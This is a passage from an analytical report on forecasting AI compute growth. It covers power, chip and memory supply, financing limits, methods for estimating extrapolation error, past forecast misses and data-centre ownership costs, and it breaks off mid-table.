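| 2027 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 210,000 | 140 megawatts | $6 billion | 160 |
| 2028 | 6 × 10^27 | 960,000 | 460 megawatts | $21 billion | 350 |
| 2029 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 4.3 million | 1.5 gigawatts | $67 billion | 740 |
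| 2030 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 19 million | 4.8 gigawatts | $220 billion | 1,600 |

The 2028 run passes the tests for chips, power and money. It would fit inside Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data centre that Epoch AI expected to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. Anthropic alone already spends about $40 billion a year on computing. The supply of text is a tighter limit, because Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion unique tokens exist, and the developer would have to repeat some of them.

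The 2030 run is much harder to supply because it would use about as many chips as the industry had sold by the end of 2025. On the slower 2.5x path, the largest run doesn't reach the size of the 2028 example until late 2029.

These conversions are sensitive to the number format. Training the 2028 model in 16-bit arithmetic on Rubin chips would require about 2 gigawatts of power and $90 billion of equipment.

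### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI made the same comparison for 2030, when training runs would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP if compute grew 4x a year. It concluded that runs of that size would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing.

| Constraint | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
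| Power across many US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The power calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to save another factor of 2, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

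It projected that US data centre capacity would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts, with 30 of those available for AI. The largest company might have a third of those 30 and put 80% of its share into one run, which would give the run 8 gigawatts. The run needed 6, so there wasn't much room for error.

The latency limit is further away. Training steps run one after another, and each takes some minimum time no matter how many chips share the work. Developers can put more tokens into each step, but beyond a certain size the extra tokens improve the model less.

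### Power and data since 2024

Power for AI has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. OpenAI forecasts that it will have a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027, and outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. If OpenAI had 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and used a third of it for one run, the most Nesov allows for pretraining, that run would have 4 gigawatts. That is about half of the 2030 estimate, more than two years early.

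Grid expansion is still slow. Epoch AI gives about ten years for a new US transmission line, five years in the queue to connect a power plant, and up to two years for a large transformer. But companies can build gas plants in under two years. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 power would cost about 40% as much as the chips it runs, so a company that can afford the chips may well pay for its own plant.

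Data now look scarcer than the 2024 analysis suggested, at least for pretraining. With r tokens per active parameter, the largest run that a given stock of text supports is:

Training compute = 6 × tokens² ÷ r

Epoch AI used the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, at which 450 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of 6 × 10^28 FLOP. Nesov uses a ratio of 120 for sparse models, at which the same text is enough for only 10^28 FLOP. The 4.5x path passes that level in late 2028.

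Data still isn't the firm limit, because Epoch AI's high estimate, which includes images, video and repeated use, is about 50 times its low estimate, and developers can also put more compute into reinforcement learning. But anyone projecting pretraining runs above 10^28 FLOP should say where the tokens will come from.

### Chips and the memory shortage

Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company could get at most a fifth of total production, the world would need to produce about 100 million by 2030, which looked like a vast expansion in 2024.

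The industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them that year. If annual sales grow at Epoch AI's rate of 2.5x a year, doubling every nine months, they would be about 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, and the cumulative total would pass 100 million in the second half of 2027. Even if annual sales stopped growing after 2026, the total would pass 100 million in 2028.

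One developer can't have all of these chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and they compete for the rest with everyone who serves models to customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to generate text grows 3.4x a year and that demand for tokens grows about 10x, though it calls these figures highly uncertain. The hourly price of a GPU had already risen about 30% by May 2026.

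Epoch AI found from quarterly production data that advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their HBM, was the tightest part of the supply chain in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory has since become the main constraint. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging's share fell.

AI chip designers have more room to increase their share of processor manufacturing than of advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor output. They can outbid phone makers for more of that output, but more HBM requires new factories or production lines converted from ordinary memory.

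Buyers have already claimed much of the next few years' memory output. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported in August that manufacturers had largely finished allocating their 2027 capacity. SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker and a supplier of HBM to NVIDIA, has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production. The company warns that the shortage could last through 2030 (*The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, Ganglani, 2026) and expects it to be worst in 2027 (*SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027 and continue through 2030*, TechSpot, 2026).

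SK Hynix benefits when customers believe this, because they sign longer contracts at higher prices. Other evidence supports at least the first part of the forecast. CSIS, a Washington think tank, doesn't expect the company's new plants to ease shortages before late 2027 (*The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*). The research firm IDC (2026) expects tight supply beyond 2027 in key segments, partly because manufacturers are deliberately holding back expansion. SK Hynix can afford to expand faster. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 83 trillion won, about twice the minimum of 40 trillion won it plans to spend on capacity in the whole year.

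Limited memory supply could slow growth in new computing capacity from 2.5x a year now to roughly 1.7x–1.8x. Forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2024 had production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) growing 45–60% a year. Chip speed has grown faster than memory per chip, so each gigabyte supports about 14% more computing speed every year. Multiplying the two growth factors gives this estimate. Converting more production lines to HBM, or using shorter number formats, would raise it.

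### The largest sites

The largest data centres have grown faster than total sales. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, which is 3.3x a year. Epoch AI fitted this trend to only ten record-setting sites. When it randomly varied their sizes and dates within plausible errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year.

The record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3x a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The difference between the two rates, about 1.4x a year, is close to the historical improvement in chip efficiency. Growth was slower from 2019 to 2025, when the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months and their power needs and hardware costs doubled every year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

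Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. QTS Cedar Rapids should then reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. Someone who checks the trend in mid-2027 may see no new record for a year and conclude that growth has ended. If Hyperion opens on time, the largest site's capacity will have grown about 3x a year since September 2024, slightly below the fitted rate.

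### How longer lead times bend the curve

Even if every constraint can be relaxed eventually, relaxing it takes time. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would soon slow for this reason. Investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because they don't know what it will earn. They pay for one step, wait for the results and then decide on the next. Each step takes longer than the last because larger projects need slower kinds of construction:

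| What the expansion requires | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. That pace would produce a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

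A simple model gives the same date. Suppose each 2.2x step takes one year plus whatever lead time has built up so far. After n steps the company is 0.34n factors of ten above its starting point, so the next step takes 1 + 0.34n years. Adding up the steps gives:

Years needed ≈ n + 0.17n²

Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 5.3 steps, which take 5.3 years without delays and about 10 years with them. The table also includes a milder case that Epoch AI considered plausible, with four months of delay per tenfold increase.

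| Years from 2025 | No delay | Four months per tenfold | One year per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $770 billion | $370 billion | $190 billion |
| 10 | $40 trillion | $4 trillion | $950 billion |

With a year of delay per tenfold increase, annual growth falls from 2.2x to about 1.3x after ten years. The amount added each year still rises, so this path lies between linear and exponential growth. For the first few years, it is hard to distinguish from slower exponential growth.

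The argument applies to all the compute a company has. The largest training run could keep growing at its old rate for another year or two if the company gave it a larger share of that compute.

### The case against longer lead times

Spending has so far grown faster than the 2.2x rate, which came from OpenAI's spending on compute between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The company's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

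Data centres have also gone up faster than the argument assumed. xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, which Epoch AI itself offered as a counterexample, and Epoch AI (2025) later found that gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less. The 2025 argument cited Hyperion as an example of a four-to-five-year lead time, with completion in late 2029 or 2030. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, Hyperion becomes the largest site in the world at the start of 2028. Developers build such campuses in phases, so they can use the first buildings while work continues on the rest.

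Investors have sometimes committed money before seeing returns. Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders arranged much of the debt before revenue grew rapidly in 2026.

But none of this shortens the time it takes to build a memory plant, so the argument may still be right about factories even though it seems to have been wrong about data centres. SK Hynix forecasts a shortage through 2030, which fits the four to five years that Epoch AI gives for a new chip factory.

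### Whether revenue can support the spending

The 2024 analysis left out investment decisions. They matter more now because spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI.

Anthropic's debt deals suggest how much revenue this spending requires. Repaying $34.5 billion over the five-year TPU lease at 6% interest takes about $8.2 billion a year. A gigawatt of buildings costs about $10.6 billion, or $1.1 billion a year over 20 years at 7.75%, the rate on one of the projects. Electricity at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $0.8 billion. The total is about $10 billion a year per gigawatt, before staff, research or profit. As a check, dividing Anthropic's $40 billion a year by the 3 to 4 gigawatts it probably had in the third quarter of 2026 gives $10–13 billion per gigawatt.

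At $45 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion buys about 22 gigawatts, which need about $220 billion of new revenue every year. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. One year's construction at this pace therefore needs about three times the two companies' combined revenue, and the next year's construction needs another $220 billion a year. AI companies don't have to cover all of this, because advertising and ordinary cloud services pay for part of the construction.

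Epoch AI calculates that if the leading developers can no longer grow by taking share from other companies, increasing their compute 4x a year would require the industry's capital spending to more than double annually. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

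In August 2026, Epoch AI argued that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. In one deal, a special-purpose company borrows $34.5 billion, buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, covers up to a reported $29 billion of losses on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

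The deal shows that lenders will take some direct risk on an AI company, but most of the money depended on Broadcom's credit. The partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. Broadcom's guarantees could approach $580 billion on the same terms, minus whatever Anthropic and others had repaid by then. Lenders probably wouldn't value the last of those guarantees as highly as the first.

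Big cloud companies have less room to fund capital spending from their own earnings than they used to. In June Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that they would need to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, so their plans would depend more on investors.

By late October SK Hynix's shares were down just over 50% from their mid-year peak, even after a 10.9% jump on the day it reported record revenue. Ganglani attributes the fall to fears that AI spending would slow because of delays in data centre construction and doubts about returns. SK Hynix postponed a share sale for its US unit Solidigm, blaming market volatility. The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korea's exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if large US technology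 companies cut their infrastructure spending.

A fall in share prices makes the next expansion more expensive for anyone who has to raise the money, and Epoch AI's case for easy financing is based on deals that lenders made before the fall. The fall doesn't by itself reduce how many chips factories make, and in October SK Hynix was still warning of a shortage.

### Gradual slowdowns and sudden stops

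Most physical limits would slow growth gradually. Memory makers add capacity every year, so a shortage slows growth but doesn't stop it. Data limits also tighten gradually, because a model learns a little less from each repetition of a text. When leading developers can no longer take compute from others, their compute will grow only as fast as the industry's, perhaps 2.5x a year instead of 4x.

The power supply grows gradually across the industry, but at a single site it can arrive all at once. If a campus's grid connection is two years late, the campus may have almost no usable capacity until it is connected, unless its owner can generate electricity on site. Developers with many sites can move work elsewhere, while a company with one large campus has to wait.

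Finance is the limit most likely to stop growth suddenly, because lenders can change their minds much faster than factories can change their output. The table shows how different levels of spending in 2027 would change the world's stock of AI chips. It starts from about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, assumes that each dollar buys 30% more computing speed than the year before, and ignores retired chips.

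| Spending on chips in 2027 | New capacity (H100-equivalents) | Growth in the total stock |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to continue the 2.5x trend | 83 million | 2.6x |
| Same as in 2026 | 43 million | 1.8x |
| Half of 2026 | 21 million | 1.4x |
| None | 0 | none |

Even if spending halved, the stock would still grow by 40%, so users might see only slower progress and higher prices. Chip suppliers and builders would be affected much sooner because their income comes from new orders. If a data centre developer had planned for the 2.5x trend, its customers would want only about a quarter of the new capacity it expected.

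## How to measure the error in an extrapolation

Checks against power, chips and money can rule out impossible projections, but they don't measure how far off the remaining ones may be. To estimate that, a forecaster needs to know where the error comes from, because some errors grow much faster than others as the forecast extends further ahead.

### Four sources of error

Growth is noisy even when its average rate is steady. Epoch AI finds that the computing speed bought per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A forecaster who used data from only before or only after that jump would have got the trend badly wrong.

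The fitted growth rate is also only an estimate, and any error in it compounds. If compute grows 2.5x a year but the fitted rate is 3x, the projection is 20% too high after one year and about six times the true value after ten.

An error in the data can produce a larger error in the forecast. Anthropic, for example, recently disclosed that outsiders had overestimated its training compute. If every figure in a series is too high by the same factor, the growth rate is still right and the forecast is off by just that factor, but if only the latest figure is too high, the growth rate is wrong too. Suppose a forecaster calculates growth from the first and last figures of a ten-year series, and the last one is four times too high. A forecast for ten years later will then be 16 times too high, because the starting point and the projected growth are each four times too high. A correction that fits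 Anthropic's models may not fit other companies' models in the series, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Finally, the trend itself can change, which is called a structural break. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since. A forecast that extended the 2023 rate for three years would have been about 14 times too high. There was no sign of the slowdown in the 2023 sales figures, but the reason for the surge, the recent arrival of ChatGPT and the H100, was a hint that it might not last.

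### The random-walk method

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives a formula for the forecast error from the first two sources, noise and uncertainty in the rate. It treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by the average rate plus a random shock, and the next year starts from where the last one ended. Fitting an ordinary trend line means assuming instead that shocks fade and the series returns to the line, which makes long forecasts look more certain than they are.

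Let σ be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks in natural logarithms, m the number of yearly changes in the data, and τ the number of years ahead.

1. The shocks over the next τ years add up. Each has variance σ², so together they contribute σ²τ.
2. The average of m past changes has variance σ²/m. The forecast multiplies this average by τ, which contributes σ²τ²/m.
3. Adding the two and taking the square root gives one standard deviation of the forecast error:

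Error ≈ σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

With σ = 0.5, ten yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, the error is 0.5 × √(10 + 10), or 2.24 in natural logs. This is a factor of e^2.24, or about 9, in either direction. Half of the variance comes from future shocks and half from not knowing the rate. If the forecaster knew the rate, the error would still be a factor of about 5.

One standard deviation covers only about two thirds of outcomes. A 90% range would be a factor of about 60 either way, after allowing for the uncertainty in σ, which was estimated from only ten changes. The projected training compute of 3 × 10^30 FLOP in 2036 would then have a range of 5 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

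Farmer and Lafond's measurements help in judging whether 0.5 is a reasonable value for σ. They found 0.24 for the price of transistors, 0.32 for hard drives and 0.38 for DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers. They also found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks. For something that changes 2.5-fold a year, their two fitted relationships give σ of about 0.5 and 0.7. But they fitted those relationships to cost data, in which only DNA sequencing changed nearly that fast.

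### How well the formula has worked

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making forecasts from past dates. For 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, they fitted the rate to five yearly changes, forecast up to 20 years ahead and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

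They explained the difference by letting shocks carry over, so that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. With the amount of carry-over that best matched the errors, the table shows one standard deviation for a forecaster with ten yearly changes:

| Years ahead | σ = 0.24 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.5, with carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5x | 2.2x | 2.5x |
| 5 | 1.9x | 3.9x | 5.9x |
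| 10 | 2.9x | 9.4x | 20x |

The simple formula is therefore a lower estimate. The test was also slightly too easy, because Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record. They excluded nuclear power, whose cost rose, but a forecaster at the time couldn't have known to do that.

The method assumes that the average rate and the size of the shocks stay the same. A forecaster estimates both from the past, so ten smooth years give a small σ and a narrow range, even if a supply limit is about to end the trend. The forecast errors Farmer and Lafond measured include the effects of past breaks in the trends of 53 technologies, and they conclude that breaks weren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is somewhat reassuring for an investor in all 53, but less so for someone building for one technology, who can't average out the effect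 of a break.

Adding a second extrapolation may not help much, because two methods that agree can both be wrong. Wright's law predicts cost from the total number of units produced so far instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Wright's law forecasts with date-based ones and found that in the vast majority of cases they missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

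A forecaster can sometimes predict a break in a trend by looking at what drives it. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that frontier language models have trained for 1.4x longer each year since 2020, and projects that training runs will reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If no other source of growth made up the difference, training compute that had been growing 5x a year would then grow about 3.6x a year. Over ten years, extrapolating the 5x rate would overestimate compute by a factor of 29, and no formula based on past noise would include that error.

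### Why early data can't reveal an S-curve

Many kinds of growth follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. The most common version is the logistic curve, where the percentage growth rate falls linearly as the quantity approaches the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the rate is 99% of its original value, and at 10% it is still 90%.

The table compares an exponential that grows 2.5x a year with two logistic curves that start out at practically the same rate:

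| Years | Exponential | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 98 | 97 | 89 |
| 7 | 610 | 575 | 379 |
| 10 | 9,500 | 4,900 | 905 |

After five years, the curve with the lower ceiling is only 9% below the exponential. Nobody would notice that gap, because Epoch AI's best estimates of training compute could be off by a factor of 3. The lower curve takes only 2.4 years to go from 10% of its ceiling to half, and by then its growth rate has halved. A large data centre ordered at the first sign of slowing would open at about that point.

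For the same reason, a forecaster can't estimate the ceiling from early data and usually has to assume one. Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues (2025), in *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure*, projected the world's number of AI agents with an exponential and a logistic curve, both starting from 50 billion in 2026. For 2028, the exponential gives 120 billion agents and the logistic 110 billion, but by 2036 the figures are 4.1 trillion and 1.8 trillion. The logistic figure depends on a ceiling of 5 trillion, which the researchers chose.

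### How long it takes to tell linear from exponential growth

The first section compared a model that grows 1.5x a year with one that adds half of its starting size every year. On the exponential path, yearly growth is always 0.405 in natural logs. On the linear path, it starts at 0.405 and falls to 0.288, 0.223, 0.182 and so on. Each year gives a forecaster one more noisy measurement of the difference between the two growth rates. The combined difference is the square root of the sum of the squared yearly differences, divided by σ.

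When the result reaches 3, choosing whichever path fits better will be wrong about one time in fifteen. That takes:

| Yearly noise (σ) | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 8 |
| 0.24 (transistor prices) | 10 |
| 0.5 | 24 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the forecaster knows the first year's true growth rate. A forecaster who has to estimate that rate too needs 10 years of data at σ = 0.1, instead of 4. At σ = 0.24, no amount of data is enough, because the later years of linear growth look just like slow exponential growth. The forecaster could still rule out growth of 1.5x a year, but couldn't show that the path was linear.

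Faster growth is easier to test because the two paths separate sooner. But a planner who has to commit within two or three years will rarely know in time which path growth is following.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted the notable AI models released each year from 2010 to 2024 for which it could estimate training compute. A straight line that adds three or four models a year fitted the counts slightly better than exponential growth did. The line gives 68 new models in 2030, while exponential growth of 18% a year gives 162. Counts had dipped since 2021. Epoch AI's most aggressive scenario assumes this was only because recent models take time to enter the database, which raises growth to 25% a year and the 2030 figure to 310. The same fifteen years of data were therefore compatible with forecasts for 2030 that differ by a factor of more than four.

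Epoch AI used exponential growth for its central case even though a straight line fitted the data slightly better. That is reasonable when the fits are this close, but the choice came from judgement about the industry, not from the data.

### OpenAI's 2018 compute trend

In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is 11.5x a year, which OpenAI rounded to 10x. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years if the financial incentive was strong enough, but warned that past trends can't show how long growth will last.

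The trend broke almost at once. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a note written nearly three years later, found that training compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the three years before. Returning to the trend would have required training a model with about 100 times GPT-3's compute.

Ordinary noise is a poor explanation for a 100x error. With about five years of data, a three-year horizon and σ = 0.5, one standard deviation is a factor of 3, so 100x is more than four standard deviations. OpenAI aimed for compute estimates accurate to within a factor of 2 or 3, and even if the last one was three times too high, the forecast would have been only about six times too high. The choice of models may have contributed, because DeepMind's Go programs, which used unusually large amounts of compute, came near the end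 of the series and made the trend steeper.

The larger problem was that developers had kept up the trend by spending more. *On AI and Compute* cites an early objection by Ryan Carey, who pointed out that the compute a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in these projects. OpenAI knew this and expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but it noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away".

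In 2018, OpenAI thought the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars. If it cost $5 million and price-performance improved 1.5x a year, spending had to grow 7.7x a year to keep compute on the trend. At that rate, the hardware for a single run would have cost $1 trillion by 2024, about six years later.

By mid-2025 the error was much larger. Extending the trend from the 2021 note's figure gives about 10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the trend was roughly 2,000 times too high.

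Someone who extended the slowdown in 2021, again from three years of data, would also have been badly wrong, this time by forecasting too little growth. Doubling GPT-3's compute every three years gives 8 × 10^23 FLOP in mid-2025, about 600 times less than Grok 4 used. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 averaged about 4.3x a year, slower than in the boom before 2018 but faster than in the lull after it.

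### Models with 100 trillion parameters

In August 2021 *Wired* published an interview in which Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, said GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. *GPT-4*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, traces the claim back to that interview. The article's author had helped spread the number himself in a September 2021 article. *Trillions of Parameters* repeated it as a rumour about OpenAI's next model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later denied it, but charts comparing a tiny GPT-3 with an enormous GPT-4 were still circulating after ChatGPT came out.

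The number seemed plausible because models had been growing fast. In the same month, VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021) quoted Feldman as saying models had become 1,000 times larger in two years. At that rate, a successor to GPT-3 would have reached 100 trillion parameters in the spring of 2022. Cerebras had announced that customers could link 192 of its machines to train models of up to 120 trillion parameters.

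GPT-4 came out in 2023 with an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, about 55 times fewer than the predicted 100 trillion, and frontier models then shrank for a while. More than five years after the prediction, the largest model with a documented size, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. TechInsights estimates that Claude Mythos 5 has 10 trillion, which is still only a tenth of the prediction.

Two of the four errors occurred here. The growth rate was based on only two years, and the data point was second-hand information from a company that sold computers for very large models. Repetition also made the evidence look stronger than it was, because a forecaster who found the number in three places might have counted three sources when all of them came from one remark.

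### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

Recent forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, the public, himself and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

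| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
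| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. He says AI progress had sped up in 2024 and, in early 2025, he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a sensible response to a possible change in trend, but the forecast will be too low if the faster trend continues and too high if the old one returns.

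His other mistake was to measure gains in percentage points rather than as ratios. On a steady trend, a step that doubles a score from 2% to 4% would later raise it from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Test scores follow an S-curve because they can't go above 100%, and in early 2025 many were still on the flat part at the bottom.

Most people, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd also predicted $225 billion of revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026, which he thinks may have been too optimistic.

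The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, overestimated the overall pace of AI progress but underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The overall grade also depends on the averaging method, since the original 65% became 75% or 84% when they averaged individual predictions instead of categories.

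Todd's six results are less independent than they look in a table. Maths scores, programming scores and revenue all rose during the same acceleration, so the results are closer to one surprise than to six. They show that forecasters underestimated that acceleration, but they are weaker evidence that forecasters will underestimate progress over the next 18 months.

### Errors run in both directions

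Forecasts of compute and model size were too high by factors of 50 to 2,000, while many forecasts of capabilities and revenue were too low. One likely reason is that when a larger model or training run becomes too expensive, developers look for cheaper ways to get the same improvement. Capabilities can then keep rising while model size falls behind its trend.

A planner therefore shouldn't raise a forecast of compute just because people have underestimated AI test scores. Too few forecasts of AI hardware or parameter counts have been checked against outcomes to calculate a reliable correction. It is safer to use a wide range centred on the best estimate, and to widen it further when the quantity has a short history or companies don't disclose the figures.

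### What to report with a forecast

Besides its central number, a forecast needs a range, the period the data cover, an exact definition of the series, and the conditions under which readers should stop using it.

Kumar and Manning (2025) do most of this well in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They give a median forecast of 165 models exceeding 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. They fitted their model to notable AI models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because the records were incomplete. They also explain that the count misses many smaller models.

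Kumar and Manning's range may still be too narrow. They started with two estimates of how fast AI compute was growing, 6.3x and 3.4x a year, which lead to a 12-fold difference in compute after four years. They gave the lower estimate three times as much weight, for an average of 4.1x, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. That puts 6.3x more than four standard deviations from the centre, so the forecast almost excludes one of the two estimates it is based on. Running the two rates separately would have shown the disagreement, though they give results for other weights in an appendix.

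A forecast needs a clear definition of what it measures as much as it needs a range. Epoch AI's two growth rates for price-performance, 30% and 49% a year, come from different series, and the higher one covers the average dollar spent on AI chips since 2023. Neither is wrong, but a reader who sees only "price-performance" can't tell which one to use. The definition should also let someone check the forecast later. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but outsiders will struggle to check this while developers keep their training compute secret.

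A forecast of training compute for 2031, based on the 2.5x rate chosen earlier, could be reported like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 3 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 90% range | 10^27 to 8 × 10^29 FLOP, assuming σ = 0.5 with carry-over |
| Data window | 2016 to 2026, with undisclosed runs marked as estimates |
| Definition | Largest single training run by any company, including reinforcement learning but not failed experiments |
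| Stop using it if | A developer's disclosure changes the 2026 starting figure by more than a factor of 4, yearly sales of AI computing power stop growing, or developers stop training models in separate runs |

The top of the range is about 700 times the bottom, which is uncomfortable to present to a board. Narrowing it would require a smaller σ and a reason to expect AI compute to be steadier than the formula's record suggests.

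## What each growth regime means for building and refreshing a data centre

A forecast with a 700-fold range can still be useful if the same plan is cheapest across most of it. In *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI*, Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cheapest way to build, equip and run an AI data centre under nine combinations of model growth and hardware growth. Their 2026 revision keeps all nine recommendations and adds tests of what happens when the trends change.

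### What a server costs to own

Total cost of ownership (TCO) spreads each purchase over its expected life and adds the yearly running costs. The table uses the study's prices and its example of a 10-megawatt data centre with about 500 H100 servers. It assumes that servers last 5 years, the network 8, and power and cooling equipment 20.

| Item | Price | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $375,000 each | $37.5 million |
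| Power equipment | $7 per watt | $3.5 million |
| Cooling equipment | $2.50 per watt | $1.3 million |
| Network | $2,000 per server, plus $600 a year | $0.4 million |
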